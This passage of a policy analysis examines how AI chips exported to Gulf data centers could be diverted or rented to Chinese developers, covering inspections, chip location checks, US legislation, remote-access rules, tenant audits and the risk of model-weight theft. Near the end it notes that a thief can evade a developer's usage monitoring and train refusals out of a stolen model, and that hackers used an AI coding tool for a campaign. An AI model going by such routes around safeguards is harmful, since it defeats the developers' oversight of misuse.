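Weight is a smaller obstacle than he implies. Commercial freight companies move two-ton loads all the time, and the alleged Super Micro scheme moved half a billion dollars' worth of servers in a few weeks. It is hard to take a heavy rack out of a working data center without anyone noticing, but not especially hard to send it to the wrong address before it gets there.

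The dummy servers are the biggest problem for the argument, because an auditor who only counted them would have found everything in order. To confirm that servers contain the right chips, an auditor has to switch machines on and read the chips' IDs. This is still feasible, so the case does not refute Sacks's broader claim that verification is possible, but it does show that a casual visit is not enough.

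It is also unclear who will count the chips. BIS has too few staff and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for it in 2027 would be enough to fix this. They suggest that accredited private auditors could do much of the work, but no accreditation system exists. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) was still urging the Commerce Department to publish the security requirements in the G42 and Humain licenses. Sacks relied on trust, telling The National's audience that he knew the Gulf partners would honor the security agreement.

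I think Sacks is right about installed racks on a large, known campus with regular outside inspections. Stealing many of them would be difficult and conspicuous. His argument is much weaker for chips in transit or in storage, and it assumes an inspection system whose terms are not public.

### Paper trails and inspections

The cheapest check is for an auditor to pick a random sample of chips and trace each from the factory to the data center by comparing the license, invoice, shipping records and warehouse receipts. This works better in the Gulf than in Southeast Asia because a few large companies place very large orders and the supply chain can be short. But documents can be false, as they allegedly were in both big cases, so the method mainly catches careless companies and unsophisticated smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low.

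An on-site inspection compares the machines in the building with a list of those that should be there. That list may be unreliable, because BIS's records show what exporters have shipped over time, not what is at a site today. BIS already requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from data centers in one of its authorization programs, and it could require the same from the Gulf operators. Inspectors also need to choose which machines to check, confirm who is showing them around, and test that the equipment works.

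The final test uses the unique secret key in each modern AI chip. An inspector can send a chip a random number and have the chip sign it with that key. A dummy server can't produce the right signature, and neither can a real chip labeled with another chip's serial number.

An inspector can test a random sample of chips this way instead of every chip. Suppose that 1% of the chips on a large site are missing and the inspector picks 300 at random from the full list. Each chip picked has a 99% chance of still being there, so the chance that all 300 are there is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. This chance hardly depends on the size of the site, as long as the site holds many more than 300 chips.

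Smaller losses are much harder to find. If only 0.1% of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of revealing the loss, and the inspector would need to test about 3,000 chips to get back to 95%. Four visits a year, each with a fresh sample of 300, would raise the chance to about 70%, provided the chips stayed missing.

How much a 0.1% loss matters depends on the size of the site. At a site with 35,000 chips, it is 35 chips, or half a rack, which would do little for a Chinese developer. On a 1 GW campus, it is about 400 chips. Inspections are most likely to miss small losses, which matter least individually but would add up across many sites. The calculation also assumes that the inspector picks from the complete list. If the operator chooses which hall to show, 300 perfect results are very weak evidence about the other halls.

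Video can replace some in-person inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses sealed cameras to monitor nuclear material, and an auditor can direct an employee with a camera through a data center in real time. Video inspection costs less than sending an inspector, but AI makes the footage easier to fake. It may become more attractive if the Emirati campus spreads over several sites.

### Asking for a chip back

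Avellar and Grunewald describe a proposal for checking chips without on-site inspections. BIS would choose serial numbers at random, and the operator would have 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to an American embassy or consulate. Staff there would confirm the chips' identity and send them back. A late or missing chip would prompt an investigation.

This avoids the problem of a staged warehouse, because the operator doesn't know in advance which chips it will have to produce. The deadline for producing them has to be shorter than the time it would take to bring a chip back from abroad. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognize a fake chip.

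The method suits small samples, which are less likely to reveal losses. A sample of 30 returned chips has a 26% chance of exposing a 1% loss, and it takes 300 chips to have the same chance of exposing a 0.1% loss. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centers already replace failed chips, but their figures come from older machines. Removing a single GPU from a liquid-cooled GB300 rack is probably harder, so an operator might reasonably ask to have the chip tested in place. Avellar and Grunewald would first use the method in countries where they see a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Their examples do not include the Gulf states.

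### Finding a chip by its reply time

Location verification can check where a chip is between visits. A server at a known place, called a landmark, times how long the chip takes to return a signed reply. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each kilometer between the two adds roughly 10 microseconds to the round trip, because signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 500 km of the server. The true distance will be shorter, because the chip and the network equipment use up some of the time. Even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be only 750 km.

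A 500 km circle around Abu Dhabi covers all of the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain and part of southern Iran, so it locates a chip in the Gulf only roughly, but it works fairly well for showing that the chip isn't in China. The nearest Chinese territory is more than 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take over 20 milliseconds. This leaves room for ordinary network delays, each millisecond of which adds about 100 km of uncertainty to the distance estimate.

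A fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or a congested network. A chip taken to China would most likely not reply at all, and neither would one that was switched off, broken or still in its box. The system therefore produces a list of chips that did not reply, and someone has to look for them in person. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using reply times as a continuous first check and carrying out inspections when something looks wrong.

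Other weaknesses concern who controls the equipment. An adversary who takes over a landmark server can use it to give false assurance. Nvidia's optional service for reporting on a customer's chips relies on software that the operator installs and can remove. Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a small mobile radio inside the chip's package so that the reply bypasses the operator's computers. They have tested this only in simulation, and it would not help with chips already in the Gulf. No version of the method can detect a sale to a barred company nearby.

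Cost is not the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, far less than a single order of 35,000 chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some of these checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included it, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). In mid-October the Senate version was still a committee text, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares with the bill passed by the full House. Republican and Democratic leaders in the House have backed adding chip restrictions to the final version. Tim Scott, the Republican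 chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). As of that date, the act was not yet law.

The chip industry has publicly questioned whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The company has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to Lau, Frame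 and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), which suggests that it sees some value in the method.

The Chip Security Act may demand less than its supporters suggest. The text that the House committee passed, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. Location checks would qualify, but so would periodic on-site audits, and the department would choose. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced. That criticism seems fair after the Super Micro case, where the alleged smugglers had time to prepare the warehouse. The requirement applies to chips when they are exported or transferred, so it may not cover those that reach the Gulf before it starts.

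A separate bill, which the Senate has passed, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. This may do more than another inspection when the owner of the chips is the smuggler, because sending a few hundred racks to China takes drivers, technicians and accountants, any of whom could report it.

### What legal sales do to the motive

Since January 2026, Chinese companies have had a lawful way to apply for some of the chips that smugglers were selling. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse all such exports to China and began considering applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a model from the generation before Blackwell. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the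 buyer must screen its remote users. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

The change covers only exports from the United States, so it does not let a Gulf company sell its used H200s to China. BIS still presumes that it will refuse re-exports from other countries.

The legal trade approved so far could be much larger than the illegal one. According to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested for Chinese buyers. Smuggling at the rate of the $1 billion quarter of 2025 would come to about 110,000 chips a year at Earthmade's prices. If the approved chips had arrived, few Chinese companies would have needed to pay a smuggler for an H100. But none had shipped by May, and Nvidia later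 halted its H200 shipments to China, as Lau and colleagues report. So far the rule has probably done little to reduce demand for smuggled chips.

Even a working legal trade would remove little of the motive for diverting chips from the Gulf. The campuses there are filling up with Blackwell chips, which the January rule doesn't cover. Buyers who can get H200s legally have less reason to smuggle older chips, but they may still pay a high price for newer ones. There is already some sign of this demand. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

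The November 2026 rule on remote access may add to the pressure to smuggle chips. A Chinese developer that can rent Blackwell chips abroad has little need to smuggle them, and the rule makes renting harder. The Chinese company Moonshot AI recently canceled a $150 million contract to lease B300s, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Developers in that position may settle for Chinese chips or look for a less careful provider, but some may turn to smugglers.

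## Renting computing time to Chinese developers

A Chinese company can train a model on Blackwell chips without owning any by renting them in another country and working over the internet. Chinese technology groups have become the biggest customers of data centers in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Until November 2026, most companies in this trade believed such rentals were legal. BIS now requires a license for the larger ones and maintains that those rentals broke the rules all along.

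### What crosses the border

Suppose a developer in Beijing rents a few thousand GPUs in Abu Dhabi. The provider reserves the machines and opens accounts, and the developer's engineers log in from China. They upload their program and training data and start the run. The text for a large language model might take up 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit line can carry in about 13 hours. During the run, the engineers periodically save a copy of the unfinished weights, called a checkpoint. When the run ends, they download the final weights, which takes about 13 minutes on the same line for a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each.

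The chips stay in Abu Dhabi, and nobody in China receives anything the United States controls. The developer already owned the data, and the United States dropped its plan to control exports of model weights along with the diffusion rule.

To serve a finished model, the developer uploads the weights once and leaves them on the rented machines, which process users' requests. If the provider ends the contract, the service stops until the developer finds other chips, whereas a developer who rented the machines for training and has finished loses nothing.

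### The law before November 2026

Cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 dealt with chip deliveries and did not change that understanding. Exporters were unsure whether BIS still enforced the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, because the diffusion rule had moved part of the requirement into a section about destinations. The guidance confirmed that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

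A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Dubai could therefore buy servers only from a licensed supplier, but it could still rent time on identical servers that an Emirati company had bought lawfully.

Some rules have always applied to renting. BIS's 2025 policy on Chinese companies' models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction covers Americans who help train the models as well as exporters, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. An American engineer at a Gulf company may therefore need a license to help train such a model, even if the company already owns the chips. Whether exporters or Americans need a license depends on what they know about the model's purpose, which a customer building a military model is unlikely to disclose.

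BIS now reads the old law much more broadly. Its 2023 rule restricted exports of chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The agency now argues that a chip in Malaysia is "for" a Chinese company if that company receives its computing time, and that renting has therefore needed a license since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this reading will surprise many companies. It is also hard to reconcile with BIS's long-standing advice on cloud services, which the defense will surely quote if prosecutors charge someone over an old lease.

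### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies to data centers anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. That group has 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

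BIS measures the amount by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The limit is a total of 12 million across all the chips. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 750 of them reach the limit. A B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000, so around 330 reach it.

The rule covers rented computing by regulating the end use of the hardware. An exporter needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center that serves, or will serve, a Chinese company above the limit. The operator needs one if it starts such a service on chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS treats this change of use as a transfer, even though the hardware has not moved. Operators that already had such customers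 must get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to further chips.

Splitting a rental between sites does not avoid the limit if the data centers share computing resources or workloads. Renting through an intermediary does not avoid it either, because the rule covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for each user.

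| Tenant on a Gulf campus | License needed for the rental? |
|---|---|
| Chinese developer training a language model on 8,000 Blackwell chips | Yes |
| Singaporean company using 2,000 H100s on behalf of a Chinese developer | Yes, once the exporter or operator knows |
| Chinese developer using 200 H100s for an ordinary commercial model | Not on account of the new limit |
| Chinese retailer using 2,000 H100s to recommend products | No |
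| Chinese company training a model for military intelligence, on any number of chips | Possibly, under the older end-use rules |
| American software company | No |

Whether a site needs a license to serve small tenants depends on whether BIS applies the limit to each customer or to all of them combined. National Law Review describes the limit as applying to computing for "a company", while Holland & Knight write of "companies". If BIS counts each customer separately, a site could serve ten Chinese developers with 700 H100s each without needing a license.

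The recommender exemption creates another gap. A social media company might rent thousands of chips to rank videos and use some of them at night to train a language model. Because the company's name and ownership would raise no concerns, only a check on what the chips were doing could reveal the training.

BIS has also warned governments in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that if they tolerate evasion, it may restrict imports from their countries or downgrade their export control status. The UAE, which gained a favorable status only in July, could lose a lot from either measure.

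### A rule on uncertain ground, and a stalled bill

The rule is in force but may not last in its present form. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

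WilmerHale also doubts that Congress has given BIS the necessary power. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS had supported a bill to add remote access to that list, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. A cloud company could cite that support against the agency in court. BIS can answer that it is regulating what happens to an American chip after export, which it has long done for other goods. That argument is stronger against an exporter who ships chips to a known Chinese rental business than against a Gulf operator who merely accepts a new customer.

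The bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and a bipartisan group of senators has sponsored a companion version. It would remove most of the doubt about the November rule by letting BIS require licenses for remote access and impose penalties. The bill was still pending in the Senate on 12 November, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

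Congress might still restrict remote access to advanced chips through the annual defense bill. Lawmakers have circulated a revised AI OVERWATCH Act as a possible addition. According to Lau and colleagues, it would bar China for good from buying top-end chips or using them over a network. It was still a proposal at the start of December. *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Its sponsors had American cloud companies in mind, so it would do little about tenants of G42 or Humain.

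### Is a cloud tenant an "end user" in the UAE?

The July 2026 rule waives the license for chips in the UAE only if all end users are on the approved list. If tenants count as end users, G42 could not use the waiver for chips it meant to rent to an unlisted company of any nationality.

The Federal Register text refers to section 748.5(f) of the export regulations for the meaning of "end user", which describes a person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the exported items. A cloud tenant uses the chips but would not normally receive them. The approved list also suggests that tenants are not end users. It includes Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which earn much of their cloud income by renting machines to thousands of outside customers. If each customer had to be on the list, the waiver would be almost useless to the companies BIS wrote it for.

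The better view is that an ordinary tenant is not an end user. BIS's new reading of "for an entity" gives the opposite view some support, because it treats the chips as being for a customer who receives only computing time. But that 2023 phrase is looser than the definition of an end user, and BIS has not applied the new reading to the UAE waiver. A tenant that takes over a whole hall, brings its own staff and controls the servers for most of their working life would be a harder case.

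The answer has mattered less for large Chinese tenants since November, because approved status does not override the new control. It still matters for rentals below the limit. Under the more likely reading, G42 may import chips without a license and rent 300 H100s to a Chinese developer, if the bilateral framework and G42's contracts allow it.

### Who has been renting

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The law at the time treated obtaining chips and using them remotely very differently. If the Thai party had acquired the chips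 lawfully, most lawyers would have considered Moonshot's remote use legal.

The official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries from which smugglers send chips into China and, separately, those where Chinese companies use chips remotely. At that point, the staff had no clear power to stop the remote use.

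Other reported leases are much larger. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in Southeast Asian data centers, and that ByteDance and Alibaba have been seeking similar long-term deals. The Tencent deal involves nearly three times as many chips as G42's first license. Moonshot has discussed renting 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its users. Much of this information comes from unnamed sources, and the talks may not lead to deals.

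The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether chips are being rented out or smuggled. Megaspeed bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and faced suspicions that it had helped Chinese customers get around the export controls. It denies illegally diverting chips to China. Commerce agents investigated the company for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to Lau and colleagues. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List. The listing does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled chips or rented them out, and it restricts the company's future purchases without disabling the chips it already has.

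In early November, some Chinese companies anticipating tighter rules contacted data center operators about reserving capacity, and a large Chinese cloud provider discussed doing the same, three people told Reuters, according to the AsiaOne report. Grey-market traders began stockpiling restricted chips at about the same time. This is consistent with buyers switching between renting and smuggling when either becomes harder, but a few weeks of stockpiling is weak evidence.

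### Nvidia's quota

Nvidia has verbally told its cloud partners that, wherever they operate, they must provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* describes a similar policy, under which Nvidia refuses to sell to buyers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. Existing leases may continue.

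The quota allows far more than the November rule does. A provider with 35,000 chips could rent about 17,000 of them to Chinese companies and still comply. The policy mainly affects providers in Southeast Asia, some of which say they cannot find enough other customers.

On its own, the quota might even have pushed Chinese demand toward the Gulf. An operator there whose main tenants were government ministries and American software companies would have plenty of room left for Chinese ones. But since November the federal rule has required such an operator to get a license for any large Chinese tenant, which removes most of this room.

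### What this means for Gulf sites

The leases described above are in Southeast Asia and Europe. They show that Chinese developers want this kind of capacity and that providers will rent it to them, but they are weak evidence for or against similar leasing in the Gulf. The large campuses there have only begun to receive chips, and companies can sign leases without disclosing them.

The Tencent deal is relevant to custody because Oracle, one of the eight American companies on the UAE's approved list, is due to help operate Stargate UAE. If Oracle leases 100,000 GPUs to Tencent in Southeast Asia, having an American operator evidently does not by itself keep Chinese tenants out. But an American operator's managers and records are within reach of American courts, and BIS can demand its customer list and fine the company if the list is false.

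Investigators have less direct access to a site that the host country's own company operates. The exporter must obtain records of the data center's customer checks, and if the data center refuses to provide them, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before shipping. The strongest pressure on G42 or Humain is the prospect of losing chips they have yet to receive. Humain expects to need 400,000 over four years, and G42's approval expires in April 2027. Neither has much reason to risk those deliveries for one Chinese contract, at least while most of the hardware is still on order.

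Avellar and Grunewald say G42 is also developing an assurance framework for Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, to make it clearer what customers use the computing for. Its value will depend on who can inspect the records. Humain's known promise not to buy Huawei equipment applies only to suppliers, so a company could keep it and still rent computing to any Chinese developer.

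When renting was still legal in Thailand and Malaysia, a ban in the Gulf alone would have sent Chinese customers elsewhere with little difficulty. The November rule applies everywhere, so a Gulf site now adds risk only if an unlicensed tenant could stay hidden there longer than in another country.

### Checking who the tenant is

"Know your customer" (KYC) checks begin before the customer gets an account. Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for companies that buy chips, and a cloud provider could use most of it. The provider collects the customer's registration details, the names of its directors and large shareholders, and the chain of parent companies. It checks these against government blacklists and company registries, often with commercial software, and asks what the customer plans to do with the machines. An independent auditor can later check that the provider did this and did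 not avoid awkward questions.

Avellar and Grunewald rate both the checks and the audits as moderately effective. A good front company has clean papers, and the software's results depend on the quality of its records. The checks also cover the customer only as it was on the day it signed up, and a Chinese group could buy it a month later.

A Chinese company can also be linked to a customer through a loan. Singapore filings show that an Alibaba subsidiary financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. A provider that checked only shareholders could miss such a link, because a loan does not make the lender a parent company. The loan does not prove that the lender used any chips, but it is a reason to ask who pays the bills and whose engineers log in.

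Another check is to compare the customer's declared use with its line of business. A small biology laboratory that wants thousands of GPUs should prompt questions. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as weak because a deceptive customer can set up an AI startup, for which heavy use looks normal.

The checks become harder when several companies are between the chip and the user. At Oxagon in Saudi Arabia, Nebius would know its customers best, but the exporter would probably deal with another company. Unless the contracts require Nebius to pass its customer records up the supply chain, each company could truthfully report that it had checked its direct customer, even if the exporter did not know who was using the chips.

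### Counting what each tenant used

An audit of computing use starts from the provider's records instead of the customer's papers. Cluster software records which chips it assigned to whom and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers calculate each customer's total like this and report it twice a year:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

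Utilization is the share of the peak speed that the program achieves. Moonshot's European talks can serve as an example, on the assumption that it used the chips for training. A B200 has a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, without the shortcut for sparse numbers that Nvidia often includes in its headline figures. Meta reported utilization of around 40% for its Llama 3 models. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

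2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million × 8,000 ≈ 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Three months on 8,000 of these chips would be enough for that, with a good deal left over. By a standard rule of thumb, Moonshot's 2025 model, Kimi K2, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, which the rented cluster could do in about five days. (The rule is six operations per active parameter for each word fragment of training text, and Moonshot reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion fragments.) The largest American runs of 2025 used several times 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimates, well beyond what the cluster could do in three months.

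These comparisons cover only the final training run. Developers also use a lot of computing on failed attempts and small experiments, and training a model like Kimi K2, which uses only part of its network for each word, often uses a smaller share of the chips' peak rate. But the 8,000 chips could do more if the developer trained at 8-bit precision, which doubles that peak rate.

By the same calculation, a tenant just under the November rule's limit, with about 750 H100s, could do 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. In a little under four months, it could match the computing used in the final training run of Kimi K2. The limit would prevent a Chinese developer from training a leading 2026 model on a single unlicensed rental, but would still allow it to train a good 2025 model.

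The rule limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, but training depends on the total used over weeks or months. A tenant with 700 H100s for a year gets more than four times as much computing as one with 2,000 for a month, yet only the second is over the limit. Audits of total use would reveal cases like the first. BIS could make such audits a condition of its licenses for Gulf operators without changing the rule.

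An auditor can test the provider's figures against bills and electricity use. At a little over 2 kilowatts per chip, 8,000 busy Blackwells draw almost 20 MW, which is hard to pass off as idle equipment. The auditor can also check the pattern of use, since training usually keeps all the chips busy day and night for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls with the time of day.

A tenant can still spread its work over several providers, so that it looks like a small customer to each. This works better for running many small experiments or serving users than for one large training run, which is slow and awkward to split between distant sites. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do about fraud. A provider that wants to hide a tenant is a bigger problem, because it writes the logs. On a host-operated campus, an outside auditor would therefore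 need its own access to the cluster software and the power meters.

### Should Washington close this route?

China's chip shortage is the main argument for ending these rentals. Tom's Hardware put the 2026 supply of Chinese AI chips at up to 3.5 million, against demand far above 5 million. Renting Blackwells, which are better than the chips China makes, lets Chinese developers avoid that shortage. They can take whatever they train back to China and keep it. A government that refuses to sell the chips because of what China might train on them has the same reason to refuse to rent them.

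The opposing argument is that renting keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA programming platform, and American companies get the revenue. Washington can see the leases, or at least make providers disclose them, and can end them in a crisis. Smuggled chips offer none of these advantages. If the United States blocks these rentals, Chinese companies have more reason to switch to Huawei.

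A former congressman makes this argument in general terms in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), though he writes about chip sales and does not discuss renting. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He sees the same thing beginning in AI, where Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

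The satellite comparison fits the long run better than the next year or two. While Chinese demand far exceeds supply, Huawei can probably sell everything it makes whether or not its customers also rent abroad, so ending the rentals would mostly leave developers with less computing. Over several years, guaranteed demand could help Huawei finance more production, but the Chinese government is already working to secure that demand. It has been withholding approval for large imports of H200s, and about 600,000 of them are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing seems unwilling to let its companies depend on American chips for long, even if Washington makes that easy.

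How much a provider can achieve by ending a rental depends on what the tenant uses the chips for. A developer that loses its cluster halfway through a training run still has the last checkpoint and can continue elsewhere, but one that serves millions of users from rented chips loses the service at once. Moonshot's talks in Europe were about serving users, and the argument from dependence is strongest for that use. It is weak for large training runs, because the developer needs the chips for only a few months and then keeps the model.

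This favors treating the two uses differently. BIS could refuse licenses for large training runs but allow Chinese companies to serve users from audited sites, since the November rule requires a license rather than banning the trade outright. Serving users still helps a Chinese developer by bringing in revenue and freeing its chips at home for training. An operator would also have to keep showing that a tenant licensed to serve users had not started training, and BIS has few people to check.

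## Theft of closed model weights

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Abu Dhabi still has to train its own model. Stealing the weights of a finished American model would save it that work and might give it a better model than it could have trained. American developers have begun placing such weights on machines in the UAE because some customers there want the model to run inside the country.

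### Why a full copy has to be there

A language model writes its answer one word fragment, or token, at a time, and any token may need any part of the weights, so the chips keep all of the weights in their own fast memory. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3's weights are already public, so it serves here only as an example of size. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. Each GPU in a GB300 rack has about 288 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs ten GPUs and the rack can hold seven copies. A busy site would run many copies at once and keep another on disk for restarts.

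A developer could keep part of the model in Virginia, but each token would have to travel about 11,000 km and back. Light in optical fiber needs at least 110 milliseconds for that round trip, so a user would get no more than nine tokens a second, even if the computing took no time. The developer could also run the whole model outside the Gulf and send the text to Abu Dhabi. That would add only about a tenth of a second to the whole answer, which few users would notice.

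Speed is therefore a weak reason to put weights in the Gulf. The stronger reason is that many customers are not allowed to send their data abroad. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* mentions data-localization requirements spreading across government, healthcare and finance in the UAE. A hospital that has to keep patient records in the country needs a model that runs there.

The theft of weights is harder to notice than the theft of chips because the thief takes a copy and the originals keep working, so the developer may never find out. The thief gets the complete model, whereas a rival who distills the model's answers gets only an imitation. Ten or so GPUs are enough to run the stolen model for a small group of users, and the developer cannot recall it or switch it off. The copy loses value as better models appear, but that may take a year or more.

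The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (June 2026) explains how the company protected its model Fable 5 against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic expected some users to get around the model's refusals, so it monitored use and kept customer data for 30 days to find and stop them. Anthropic can't monitor a stolen copy running on someone else's machines, and the thief can train the refusals out of it.

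### Which models run in the Gulf

OpenAI has given the most specific public information. Since 2025 it has offered to store Emirati customers' data in the UAE, which can be done without keeping the model weights there. In August 2026 it also began letting eligible customers have the GPU work done in the UAE, which requires local weights. The only other regions with this option were the United States and Europe.

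At the end of August, the service ran only GPT-5.2, an older model. By late October, OpenAI's help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Another version of the page, of uncertain date, lists the whole GPT-5.6 family, so the current selection may differ.

OpenAI does not identify the data center. It is probably not Stargate UAE, at least for the early months of the service, because Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed that site as under construction on 18 November 2026. If it is a different site, the weights of several OpenAI models are already in another Emirati data center, and customers cannot tell from OpenAI's help page who runs it.

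In a 2025 statement on its program for other countries, OpenAI promised "hardware-backed security", strong encryption, protection against dishonest staff and that nobody would get access to its models without its direct approval. It also promised a risk review before each new deployment, since some models may be too dangerous for some sites. Such a review might explain why the Emirati service began with an older model, but so might a shortage of chips. The statement doesn't specify a security level or who holds the encryption keys, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to outside inspections.

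*Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (Free Malaysia Today, 2024) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in May 2024 that the company's partnership with G42 might eventually involve sending model weights to the UAE. One option for protecting the weights was to keep them and the chips in a "vault within a vault", a separate, locked part of the data center. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could demand financial penalties through arbitration in London and seize G42's assets in many countries. These remedies may deter G42, but they would not recover stolen weights.

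In November 2025 Smith wrote that Microsoft was using its Emirati chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reports that Microsoft had to meet American cybersecurity and physical security requirements to get a license for more chips. The details are not public.

Even less is known about Saudi Arabia. xAI and Humain said in November 2025 that they would offer xAI's Grok models across the country. Neither company appears to have said publicly which machines would hold Grok's weights or whether Humain's administrators could read them.

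### Who might take them

**Outside hackers** don't need access to the building, and AI is reducing the effort their work takes. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Anthropic's coding tool for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against roughly thirty organizations, and they broke into a few. Known campaigns of this kind have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a well-run site anywhere should have fixed. A Gulf site adds to the risk mainly because it is another place where someone can make a mistake.

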